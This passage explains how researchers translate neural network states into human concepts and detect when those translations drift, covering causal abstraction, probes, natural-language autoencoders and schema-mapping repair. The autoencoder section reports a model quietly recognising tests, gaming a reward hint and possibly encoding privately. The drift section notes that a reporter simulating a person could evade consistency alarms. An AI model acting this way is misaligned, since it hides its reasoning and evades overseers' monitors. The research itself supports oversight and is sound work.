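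The unused unit c shows why researchers need interventions. On every ordinary input, c equals S, so a model that reads S from c also satisfies the equation for causal completeness. The equation fails only when someone puts the network into a state that no input produces, such as c = 8 with p = 7 and q = −1. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing the causal equation on such states too.

### Causal abstraction

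The last row of the table is an instance of causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if an alignment map τ connects the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, and the following diagram commutes for every intervention under consideration:

```
 machine state --set S to 8--> changed state --rest of network--> output
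       |                             |                              |
       | τ                           | τ                            | h
       v                             v                              v
    (3, 4)     --set S to 8-->     (8, 4)    -----algorithm----->   20
```

One test of a translation compares two procedures. The first changes the network's state, runs the rest of the network and translates the output. The second translates the original state, changes the corresponding variable in the algorithm and runs the algorithm. If the translation is exact, both procedures always give the same answer. Real networks rarely match exactly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interventions for which the two answers agree.

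This is a stronger test than accuracy because the mapping has to predict outputs for combinations the network never encountered. It does not test whether the network's state accurately describes the world. If the predictor wrongly represents a replica as a diamond, changing that representation will still have the expected effects on its predictions.

A successful intervention may be consistent with more than one meaning of the edited variable. Suppose someone edits the vault predictor's state from "diamond present" to "diamond absent", and the predicted footage changes to an empty pedestal. Editing a variable for "the camera shows a diamond" would have the same effect. To tell these meanings apart, one could repeat the edit in a scene where the camera shows a false picture. If the variable represents the diamond itself, the predicted footage should stay the same, but any prediction about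 what a jeweller will find should change.

A failed edit can also be misleading. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, many layers read from and write to the same running set of activations. Li and colleagues point out that a probe may be able to read a fact at one layer even though changing that fact requires edits at several layers. An edit at a single layer could have no effect because a later layer restores the old value.

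### Alignment maps of unlimited power

Causal abstraction does not limit how complicated the alignment map can be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that a map that can be any function can match any network to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. An important one is that the hidden layers keep different inputs distinguishable.

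To see why, suppose the invented network is untrained, and its remaining layers turn some arbitrary internal state into the output 20. The algorithm predicts 20 when S = 8 and z = 4, so a flexible map can assign those values to that state. It can do the same for every other combination of S and z that an intervention creates, as long as the network has a suitable state for each. The diagram then commutes even though all the arithmetic happens in the map.

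Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They trained powerful alignment maps on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary, the person named only once. The models could not do this task, but the maps still reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. A perfect score on the strongest test in the table can therefore come entirely from the map.

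Barbiero and colleagues accept a similar conclusion about their own definition, under which any function is interpretable in principle. One only needs to find a translation and a human line of reasoning that make the diagram commute.

Researchers usually respond by restricting the map. Li and colleagues require them to choose a class of simple functions in advance. In the small case, a linear map from p and q to S and z has only four coefficients but must predict the output correctly for every pair of inputs, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Linearity is a weaker restriction in a large network, where a linear map between two spaces of 4,096 dimensions has almost 17 million coefficients. Researchers should therefore also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If it does equally well there, the match is not evidence of anything the network learned in training.

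Barbiero and colleagues add a restriction on meaning. They call a translation sound if every object that satisfies a sentence also satisfies its translation. Translating "red" as the Latin *rubrum* is sound, but translating it as *unum* ("one") is not, because a red zero is red but is not a one. This rules out many contrived maps, but people can check it only on objects whose properties they already know, and not, for example, on a theft that nobody noticed.

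Sutter and colleagues object that requiring a linear map assumes something about how networks encode information. Once researchers allow more complex maps, they have no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. This remains a serious problem for translating a superhuman predictor, because the right translation may be complicated. A strict limit on complexity could exclude it, while a loose one could allow maps that produce answers the network doesn't encode.

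### What happened with Othello

Research on board games shows that the choice of human vocabulary can affect a test's result. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), a group led by Kenneth Li trained a small language model to continue lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Non-linear probes recovered the contents of the squares with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent on an untrained network. Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board.

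Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work if they look for "my colour" and "the opponent's colour". The first researchers' linear probes had looked for "black" and "white", and their failure had suggested that the model's representation was not linear. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "the opponent's" on white's turn, so working out its colour means combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which no linear function can do.

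The Othello results also show that a successful probe reveals little about the rest of the network. The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues reports that later studies found the model using many brittle rules of thumb alongside its board representation. A program can also play well without a world model. For example, it could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences without representing the board.

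### A world model built from named concepts

Designers can build human concepts into a network instead of searching for them once it is finished. Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, using two simple computer games. In the harder one, an agent has to press a button to open a door between two rooms, then reach a goal without stepping on lava. A neural network takes a picture of the game and outputs how true each concept, such as "lava" or "agent", is for each square. The researchers wrote fixed rules that predict the next state from these values.

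The network learned from the rules and from a few yes-or-no labels for each whole game, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal. It had no labels for individual squares. Andreoni and colleagues measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported concepts that are correct with the share of true concepts that the network finds. A perfect score is 1. The network scored 1.00 after training on 3,200 games and 0.98 after training on only 50.

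For comparison, Andreoni and colleagues trained a purely neural world model and fitted a linear probe to its internal states, using the true concepts as labels. The probe was also almost perfect on states that came directly from a picture. They then let the model imagine future states and applied the same probe to those. The table gives the scores for the harder game:

| Training games | Agent and door, from a picture | Agent and door, after 40 imagined steps | All concepts, after 40 imagined steps |
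|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 800 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

The averages in the last column hide much of the decline because they include walls, lava and other objects that don't move. A person planning a route would care most about the agent and the door. The probe's score on pictures doesn't reveal the problem either. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that errors build up as the model repeatedly applies its imperfect predictions. If so, the fault is mainly in the machine state, although a probe trained only on states from pictures may also fit imagined states less well.

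The ablations, which removed one part of the training method at a time, show that correct rules are not enough to produce correct concepts. Under one rule, if an agent tries to move right but stays where it is, there must be a wall to its right. The network can satisfy this rule by learning to recognise walls, or by detecting no agent anywhere. To discourage the second option, the full method stops the training signal from changing the concepts in the "if" part of such rules. Without this safeguard, the F1 score in the harder game fell from 1.00 to 0.25, even with 3,200 training games. Another safeguard keeps the network from settling on definite values too early, and removing it lowered the score to 0.63.

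An earlier system that also uses rules, called NeSy-MM, produced a more misleading result. In the simpler game, the agent slides across ice until it hits a rock or the edge. With 50 training games, NeSy-MM located the agent in a picture with an F1 score of only 0.20, but after ten imagined moves the score rose to 0.49. The rules had corrected some of the errors in reading the picture, because many starting squares lead to the same stopping square. Someone who tested only the later states would wrongly credit the translation with accuracy that came from the rules.

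The method of Andreoni and colleagues also transferred well. When they made the door open and close repeatedly, their system solved 94.9 per cent of the test games without retraining its network, while the neural model solved 7.2 per cent. The comparison is uneven, because only their system received rules for the new door. The experiments also assume a world without chance events, in which every picture shows the full state and people know all the rules, which nobody could supply for a vault with a clever thief.

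### Tools that turn activations into text

Natural language autoencoders need no list of concepts. They describe an activation in words, then reconstruct the activation from that description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure how much of the variation in the activations the reconstructions capture, where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

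This score does not measure whether the descriptions are true, since the two modules could communicate in a private code. To check for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Many of the details in the descriptions are nevertheless false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the descriptions against the text that the target model was reading. They report false claims "at a substantial rate", which stayed roughly the same throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than specifics. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description had the right topic but named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions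 of several neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

Reconstruction gives only a weak incentive to leave such details out. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes an experiment on one open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, in which most names in the descriptions were false. Adding a reward for factual accuracy made the descriptions more truthful while preserving the information needed for reconstruction. But the reward only checked for exact matches with the text. A name can occur in the text without being represented in the activation, so a description could score higher without being a better translation.

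Activation oracles, which answer specific questions about activations, have a similar weakness. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some, rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by about 10 percentage points. The oracles also confidently made up explanations. The researchers find these harder to spot than made-up claims in unprompted descriptions, because the question already suggests a plausible answer.

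Claims about what a model is thinking are harder to check than claims about its input, so they need causal tests. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme with "grab it", and a description of its activations suggested that it was planning to use "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. This supports the claim that the model was planning its rhyme, but also shows that the description captured the plan only roughly.

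That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, a problem another experiment avoids. The model was supposed to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers earned a penalty, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward.

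To test translations of beliefs that nobody can observe directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken the belief. They searched the descriptions for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. These appeared in 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, and in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The signs tended to become rarer when the researchers made the test questions more realistic. These results support comparing conditions, but not treating the percentages as the model's degree of belief. On one evaluation, the method found less awareness than the model expressed openly, partly because it sampled only 50 words or word pieces from each long response.

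Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they check by other means. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English questions in Russian, the descriptions showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. The researchers therefore looked for, and found, training examples that paired questions that had been translated into English with answers left in the original language.

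Anthropic also used the descriptions when it audited Claude Mythos Preview before release, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to add checks to future audits for whether a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. Models are shifting towards reasoning that they don't write out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. According to Lindsey, this shift makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

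## Detecting when a translation has stopped holding

A test shows that a mapping works at the time of the test. Afterwards the network, the cameras, the owners' vocabulary or the contents of the vault may change, and the reporter will keep answering as fluently as before. Four kinds of change can make its answers wrong or its constraints false, and they look different from outside:

| Cause | Example in the vault | What people can observe |
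|---|---|---|
| Someone retrains the network | Pattern s7 now marks glass | Old recordings get different answers after the update |
| The inputs change | New cameras record in infrared | Old recordings get the same answers, but new scenes get more wrong ones |
| Human words change meaning | The owners stop calling laboratory-grown stones "diamonds" | People reject old answers that they once accepted |
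| The world breaks a rule | The owner buys a second diamond | Each answer is right, but together they violate a constraint |

An archive of recorded inputs, answers and human labels helps to separate these causes. If the same reporter now gives different answers on the same recordings, the network has changed. If the answers are the same, people can label the recordings again without seeing the old labels, and any differences suggest that the words have changed meaning. The archive doesn't cover new kinds of input, so people also have to check answers about recent scenes. If those answers are right but a constraint fails, the constraint is probably out of date.

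Some changes do no harm. *Mapping Maintenance for Data Integration Systems* (McCann, AlShebli and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a property website that starts writing "$185,000" as "$185K". The meaning is the same, so a good monitor should not flag the change. But if the site starts listing prices in thousands of dollars, 23400 becomes 23.4, and a mapping that reads the number as dollars is wrong even though the column is still called "price".

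### Sensors that watch a mapping

McCann and colleagues built Maveric, a system that watches for broken mappings between websites and a common database schema. It works in five steps:

1. While people know that the mapping is right, Maveric sends the website a fixed set of queries several times and saves the results.
2. It trains simple sensors on these results. Some track features such as the average length of a price, some track the layout of the page, and others check constraints such as "a house is no larger than its lot".
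3. It gives every sensor a weight of 1. Whenever the sensors together misjudge a training example, it halves the weight of each sensor that was wrong.
4. It repeats the queries on a schedule, such as once a day. Each sensor returns a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 for how likely the mapping is to be broken. If the weighted average Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ reaches a threshold, Maveric raises an alarm.
5. Before it alerts anyone, it compares the suspicious values with known formats, other websites and the results of web searches.

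The saved results contain only examples of a working mapping, so Maveric also creates examples of broken ones. For example, it converts the prices on a saved page to thousands of dollars and labels the result "broken". It also swaps the order of two columns and checks whether the program that extracts the data still produces the same table. If it does, Maveric uses the altered page as an example of a harmless change.

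McCann and colleagues tested Maveric on 114 sources in six domains, including flights, books and property. The full system had F1 scores of 82 to 98 per cent across the domains. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report results for the alarm threshold that scored best. In the three domains where volunteers had redesigned the pages, between 8 and 29 per cent of the alarms from Maveric's basic set of sensors were false, compared with about half for an earlier system.

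Maveric missed a change in which a redesigned page swapped the order date and the shipping date. The program read each date as the other, but both had the same format, so every value looked normal. This is the database version of the swapped dictionary. McCann and colleagues suggest adding the constraint that an order's shipping date can't be earlier than its order date.

The same design could work for a probe, although McCann and colleagues did not study networks. Sensors could track how often the probe answers "yes" and how its scores are distributed. To get examples of failure, people could fine-tune copies of the network until the probe no longer works.

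### Counting errors on known questions

The most direct alarm uses questions with known answers. Suppose a reporter normally gets 3 per cent of its answers wrong. The expected number of errors on 200 randomly chosen questions is 6, and people decide to raise an alarm at 13. If drift increases the error rate to 10 per cent, the expected number rises to 20.

If the errors are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution:

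P(false alarm) = Σₖ₌₁₃²⁰⁰ C(200, k) · 0.03ᵏ · 0.97²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.8%

P(missed drift) = Σₖ₌₀¹² C(200, k) · 0.10ᵏ · 0.90²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 3.2%

Here C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are wrong. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other:

| Alarm at | False alarms | Missed drift to 10% | Missed drift to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 errors | 4.0% | 0.8% | 58% |
| 12 errors | 1.8% | 1.7% | 70% |
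| 13 errors | 0.8% | 3.2% | 80% |
| 14 errors | 0.3% | 5.7% | 87% |

With the alarm set at 13 errors, a weekly test would give a false alarm about once in two and a half years. It would probably catch a rise in the error rate to 10 per cent in the first week, but would take about five weeks on average to catch a rise to 5 per cent. These figures assume new questions each week. If neither the network nor the questions change, a deterministic reporter makes the same errors every time, so repeating the test gives no new information.

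The test cannot detect drift that affects only questions nobody can check. Suppose 5 per cent of the questions people ask concern scenes with possible camera tampering, and nobody knows the answers. After an update, the reporter gets all of these wrong but is as accurate as before on everything else. Its overall error rate rises from 3 to about 8 per cent, yet the 200 known questions still produce 6 errors on average, and the chance of an alarm is still 0.8 per cent. Using 20,000 known questions would not help. The test could catch such errors only if it included staged thefts, where the answers are known.

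### Alarms that need no known answers

Constraints can be checked on every machine state, including those that nobody can label. When a constraint makes the chase fail, at least one of the facts, rules or constraints is wrong. Probes make occasional errors, so some failures occur even when the mapping is sound, and a monitor should watch for a rise in the failure rate. Suppose "no object is in two places" normally fails in 10 of every 10,000 machine states, and drift raises this to 30. If the failures are independent, an alarm set to go off at 20 or more failures per 10,000 states will do so falsely about 0.3 per cent of the time and miss the drift about 2 per cent of the time.

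Only drift that makes the answers inconsistent raises this number, so a reporter could switch to simulating a person without setting off the alarm.

Disagreement between two probes is another signal that needs no labels. Suppose two probes answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 3 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.8 per cent of questions. If one probe's error rate rises to 10 per cent, they disagree on 12.4 per cent. On 1,000 unlabelled questions, disagreements would rise from about 58 to 124, an increase that chance would almost never produce.

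Comparing the two probes doesn't reveal errors they share. Suppose an update makes both give the same wrong answer to 7 per cent of questions, while their other errors stay independent. Each is now wrong on about 10 per cent of questions, but they disagree on only 5.4 per cent, slightly fewer than before. A check that uses separate evidence, such as a weight sensor under the pedestal, would be better than a second probe on the same network.

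### Repairing rules after a known change

Once people know what changed, they may be able to repair the mapping without starting again. Velegrakis, Miller and Popa, in *Mapping Adaptation under Evolving Schemas*, describe a tool called ToMAS that does this one edit at a time. It responds to each type of edit differently:

| Edit to a schema | What ToMAS does |
|---|---|
| Add a constraint | Extends the affected rules by chasing them with the new constraint |
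| Remove a constraint | Splits the rules that relied on it into the largest parts that remain valid |
| Add a field | Leaves the rules alone, since nothing shows how people want to use the field |
| Remove a field | Deletes the parts of rules that used it, and any rule left with nothing to translate |
| Rename or move a field | Updates the references, and for a move also chases the affected rules again |

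Sometimes several repairs are possible. In one example, a database lists research grants and companies, and a new constraint requires each grant's recipient to be a company. ToMAS can now fill in the "leader" of the company behind each project, but the source lists both an owner and a chief executive. Both fit the schemas, so the tool returns two versions of the rule for a person to choose between.

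ToMAS reduces work because people check only the repaired rules. Without it, they would have to match the fields again and check every rule that a mapping generator proposes. For the largest schema in the tests, this would mean 15 matches and 60 rules. If ToMAS returned three rules, people would check 3 items instead of 75. Velegrakis and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks as edits accumulate.

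A second approach treats the whole change as a mapping. Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues (2011), in *Schema mapping evolution through composition and inversion*, a chapter of *Schema Matching and Mapping*, edited by Bellahsene, Bonifati and Rahm, start from an old mapping M. If M′ translates the old human vocabulary into a new one, composing M with M′ handles that change. If M″ translates the old machine vocabulary into a new one, they first reverse it to get M†. The repaired mapping is

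M† ∘ M ∘ M′,

which applies M† first. For one rule in the vault, this might give:

```
Old rule, M              Sig(x, s7)   →  Diamond(x)
New human words, M′      Diamond(x)   →  Gem(x, diamond)
New machine terms, M″    Sig(x, s7)   →  Code(x, c3)
Reversed, M†             Code(x, c3)  →  Sig(x, s7)
Repaired rule            Code(x, c3)  →  Gem(x, diamond)
```

If the new network also used c3 for glass, the reversed rule would be wrong, for the reasons given in the discussion of inverses.

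In *Semantic Adaptation of Schema Mappings when Schemas Evolve*, Yu and Popa compare composition with the edit-by-edit method. Both methods need a description of the change, which is usually missing when someone retrains a network.

### Why composition needs second-order rules

Composing two mappings made of ordinary rules does not always give a mapping made of ordinary rules. Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues, in *Composing Schema Mappings*, show this with students and courses, but the example also works in the vault. Suppose the predictor follows a moving figure t and records each object x that it held. One mapping copies these facts and adds that every figure is some person. A second mapping then works out who took what:

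```
First mapping     Held(t, x)                →  Had(t, x)
                  Held(t, x)                →  ∃p Person(t, p)
Second mapping    Person(t, p) ∧ Had(t, x)  →  Took(p, x)
```

Together, the two mappings require that one person took everything a given figure held. The obvious shortcut, `Held(t, x) → ∃p Took(p, x)`, loses this, because it allows a different person for each object. A longer rule can cover two objects:

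```
Held(t, x) ∧ Held(t, y)  →  ∃p (Took(p, x) ∧ Took(p, y))
```

But three objects need a still longer rule, and so on, so no finite set of ordinary rules is enough. If the longest right side in such a set has n facts, the chase never puts the same new null into more than n facts, but a figure that held n + 1 objects requires the same unknown person to appear in n + 1 facts.

A second-order rule solves this by stating that a function exists:

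∃f ∀t ∀x (Held(t, x) → Took(f(t), x))

The function f assigns a person to each figure. Since f(t) does not depend on x, the same person took every object. Fagin and colleagues prove that second-order rules of this kind, which may also contain equalities between terms such as p = f(t), can express the composition of any sequence of mappings made of source-to-target rules. The chase still works with these rules and, when they are fixed, finds the certain answers to positive queries in polynomial time.

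The guarantee does not extend to mappings with target constraints. *Composition with Target Constraints*, by Arenas, Fagin and Nash, shows that these second-order rules cannot always express the composition of two such mappings, and introduces a richer kind of rule for this purpose. Ordinary rules are enough when the first mapping is global-as-view and neither mapping has target constraints, because the first mapping then introduces no unknown values.

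### Probes on a retrained network

When a company retrains a model, the easiest option is to keep the old probe and check whether it still works. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to a chat version of each model and to a version trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

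A rotated direction therefore does not by itself show that a probe has failed. Rotation by an angle θ would alone leave a share cos θ of the separation between the two groups, or 0.82 at 35 degrees, but the probes on the reasoning models kept 0.88 to 0.98. The size of the rotation also did not predict the change in AUC. However, a probe that transfers well can still have its original faults. On a second test set, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

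A stable AUC also does not guarantee that a fixed threshold still works, since AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones, and the threshold is 1.5. The probe then flags about 7 per cent of harmless requests. If an update adds 1 to every score, AUC stays at 0.98, but the probe now flags about 31 per cent of harmless requests. A mapping that turns scores into facts would produce many more false facts, so people should check the threshold after every update.

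How well a probe transfers can also depend on which part of the computation it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied probes for the authorship of a text in models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The probes transferred with little loss when they read the model's state at the words of the text, but only partially when they read it at the position where the model forms its answer. A monitor that reads the answer position may therefore need retraining sooner.

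How well a probe keeps working as a model trains also depends on the type of probe. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict how well a model would do on test tasks as its training continued. One type, trained after 200,000 steps, still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final model. Another type's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later versions, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

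Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between models from different developers. They ran 600 neutral sentences through both models and found the rotation that best lined up the two sets of activations. On three tasks about the content of a prompt, such as whether it was unsafe, the rotated probes kept 94 to 99.5 per cent of the above-chance AUC of probes trained on the new model. On whether statements were true, they kept 86 per cent.

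More flexible maps matched the 600 sentences better but transferred the probes less well, because they stretched and shrank the directions the probes relied on. The alignment between two sets of activations is therefore a poor measure of whether a translation still holds.

The probes also did worse at predicting sycophancy, or whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for the type of probe that transferred best. On one subset of the prompts, almost all of this loss occurred because the two models behaved differently. The probe could still detect the old pattern, but the pattern no longer predicted what the new model would do.

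A changed reading is similarly ambiguous when fine-tuning is meant to alter what a model believes. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) applies fixed truth probes to fine-tuned versions of a model to measure how coherent their beliefs are. If the readings change, the model's beliefs may have changed, or only the way it encodes them. Interventions on the fine-tuned model could help distinguish these two cases.

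### Comparing the features of two models

A probe tests one concept at a time, but researchers can also compare many features at once, as in several studies Tsatsos describes. In 2025 Minder and colleagues used crosscoders, which learn a single dictionary of features for a base model and its chat version. The dictionary shows which features the two models share and which are new and therefore need a new translation rule.

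Kissane and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model to the chat version. They replaced the chat model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next word remained. Mistral-7B kept 98.85 per cent, against 99.01 per cent with an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. For the smaller Gemma v1 2B, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

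Good reconstruction can hide changes in single features. Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that base-model autoencoders reconstructed chat activations only 7 to 8 per cent worse, but the features activated in different patterns, which they call feature drift. A rule that reads one feature could then be wrong even though the dictionary as a whole still fits. People should therefore re-test the features their rules use rather than rely on average reconstruction quality.

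### Carrying a concept into a new ontology

The hardest case is a predictor that starts to divide up the world differently. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that has adopted a new world model but whose goals still refer to the states of the old one. De Blanc proposes looking for probabilistic maps between the two models' states for which translating a state and then acting gives nearly the same result as acting and then translating. The agent can then value each new state according to the old states it corresponds to.

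The same method could carry a human concept from an old model to a new one. Suppose the old model has two states, "diamond in the vault" and "diamond gone", while the new model has three, in which the pedestal holds a real diamond, a replica, or nothing. If the only action is to take whatever is there, the real diamond and the replica behave alike. The best map sends both to "diamond in the vault", so the reporter would call the replica a diamond.

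If a jeweller also inspects the stone, the old model predicts that the jeweller will confirm any stone in the vault as genuine. No translation of the replica state fits this prediction, so even the best map leaves a mismatch. The mismatch is a useful warning that the new model contains something the old concepts cannot describe. But de Blanc's method needs an explicit list of states and actions for both models, which nobody has for a large network.

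The ELK proposal mentioned earlier would follow a predictor's internal variables through its training, which would avoid having to match two finished models. If people know that the next batch of data will teach the network to recognise cats, they can watch for a new part that responds to cats. At each later checkpoint, they would interpret that part using its current behaviour, its earlier interpretations and the training data from around that time. Doing this by hand would be too slow, so a trained reporter would have to do most of it.

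The proposal draws on the philosophy of language, where some theories hold that a name's meaning depends partly on how people introduced it. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus, but people learned something when they found out that the two were the same. Variables with different histories may likewise differ in meaning. A small, early network may also be easier to understand fully, and people could then try to update their understanding as it grows.

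The measurements of probe transfer give some support to this plan, because much of a model's code seems to survive ordinary updates. But small losses can add up over many checkpoints. If each update kept 98 per cent of a probe's above-chance accuracy, about 36 per cent would remain after 50 updates, so people would have to correct the interpretation along the way. An early mistake could also pass from one checkpoint to the next. If the network reorganised its concepts abruptly, people could tell from the record when the old terms stopped working, but they would have to work out what the new ones meant from scratch.
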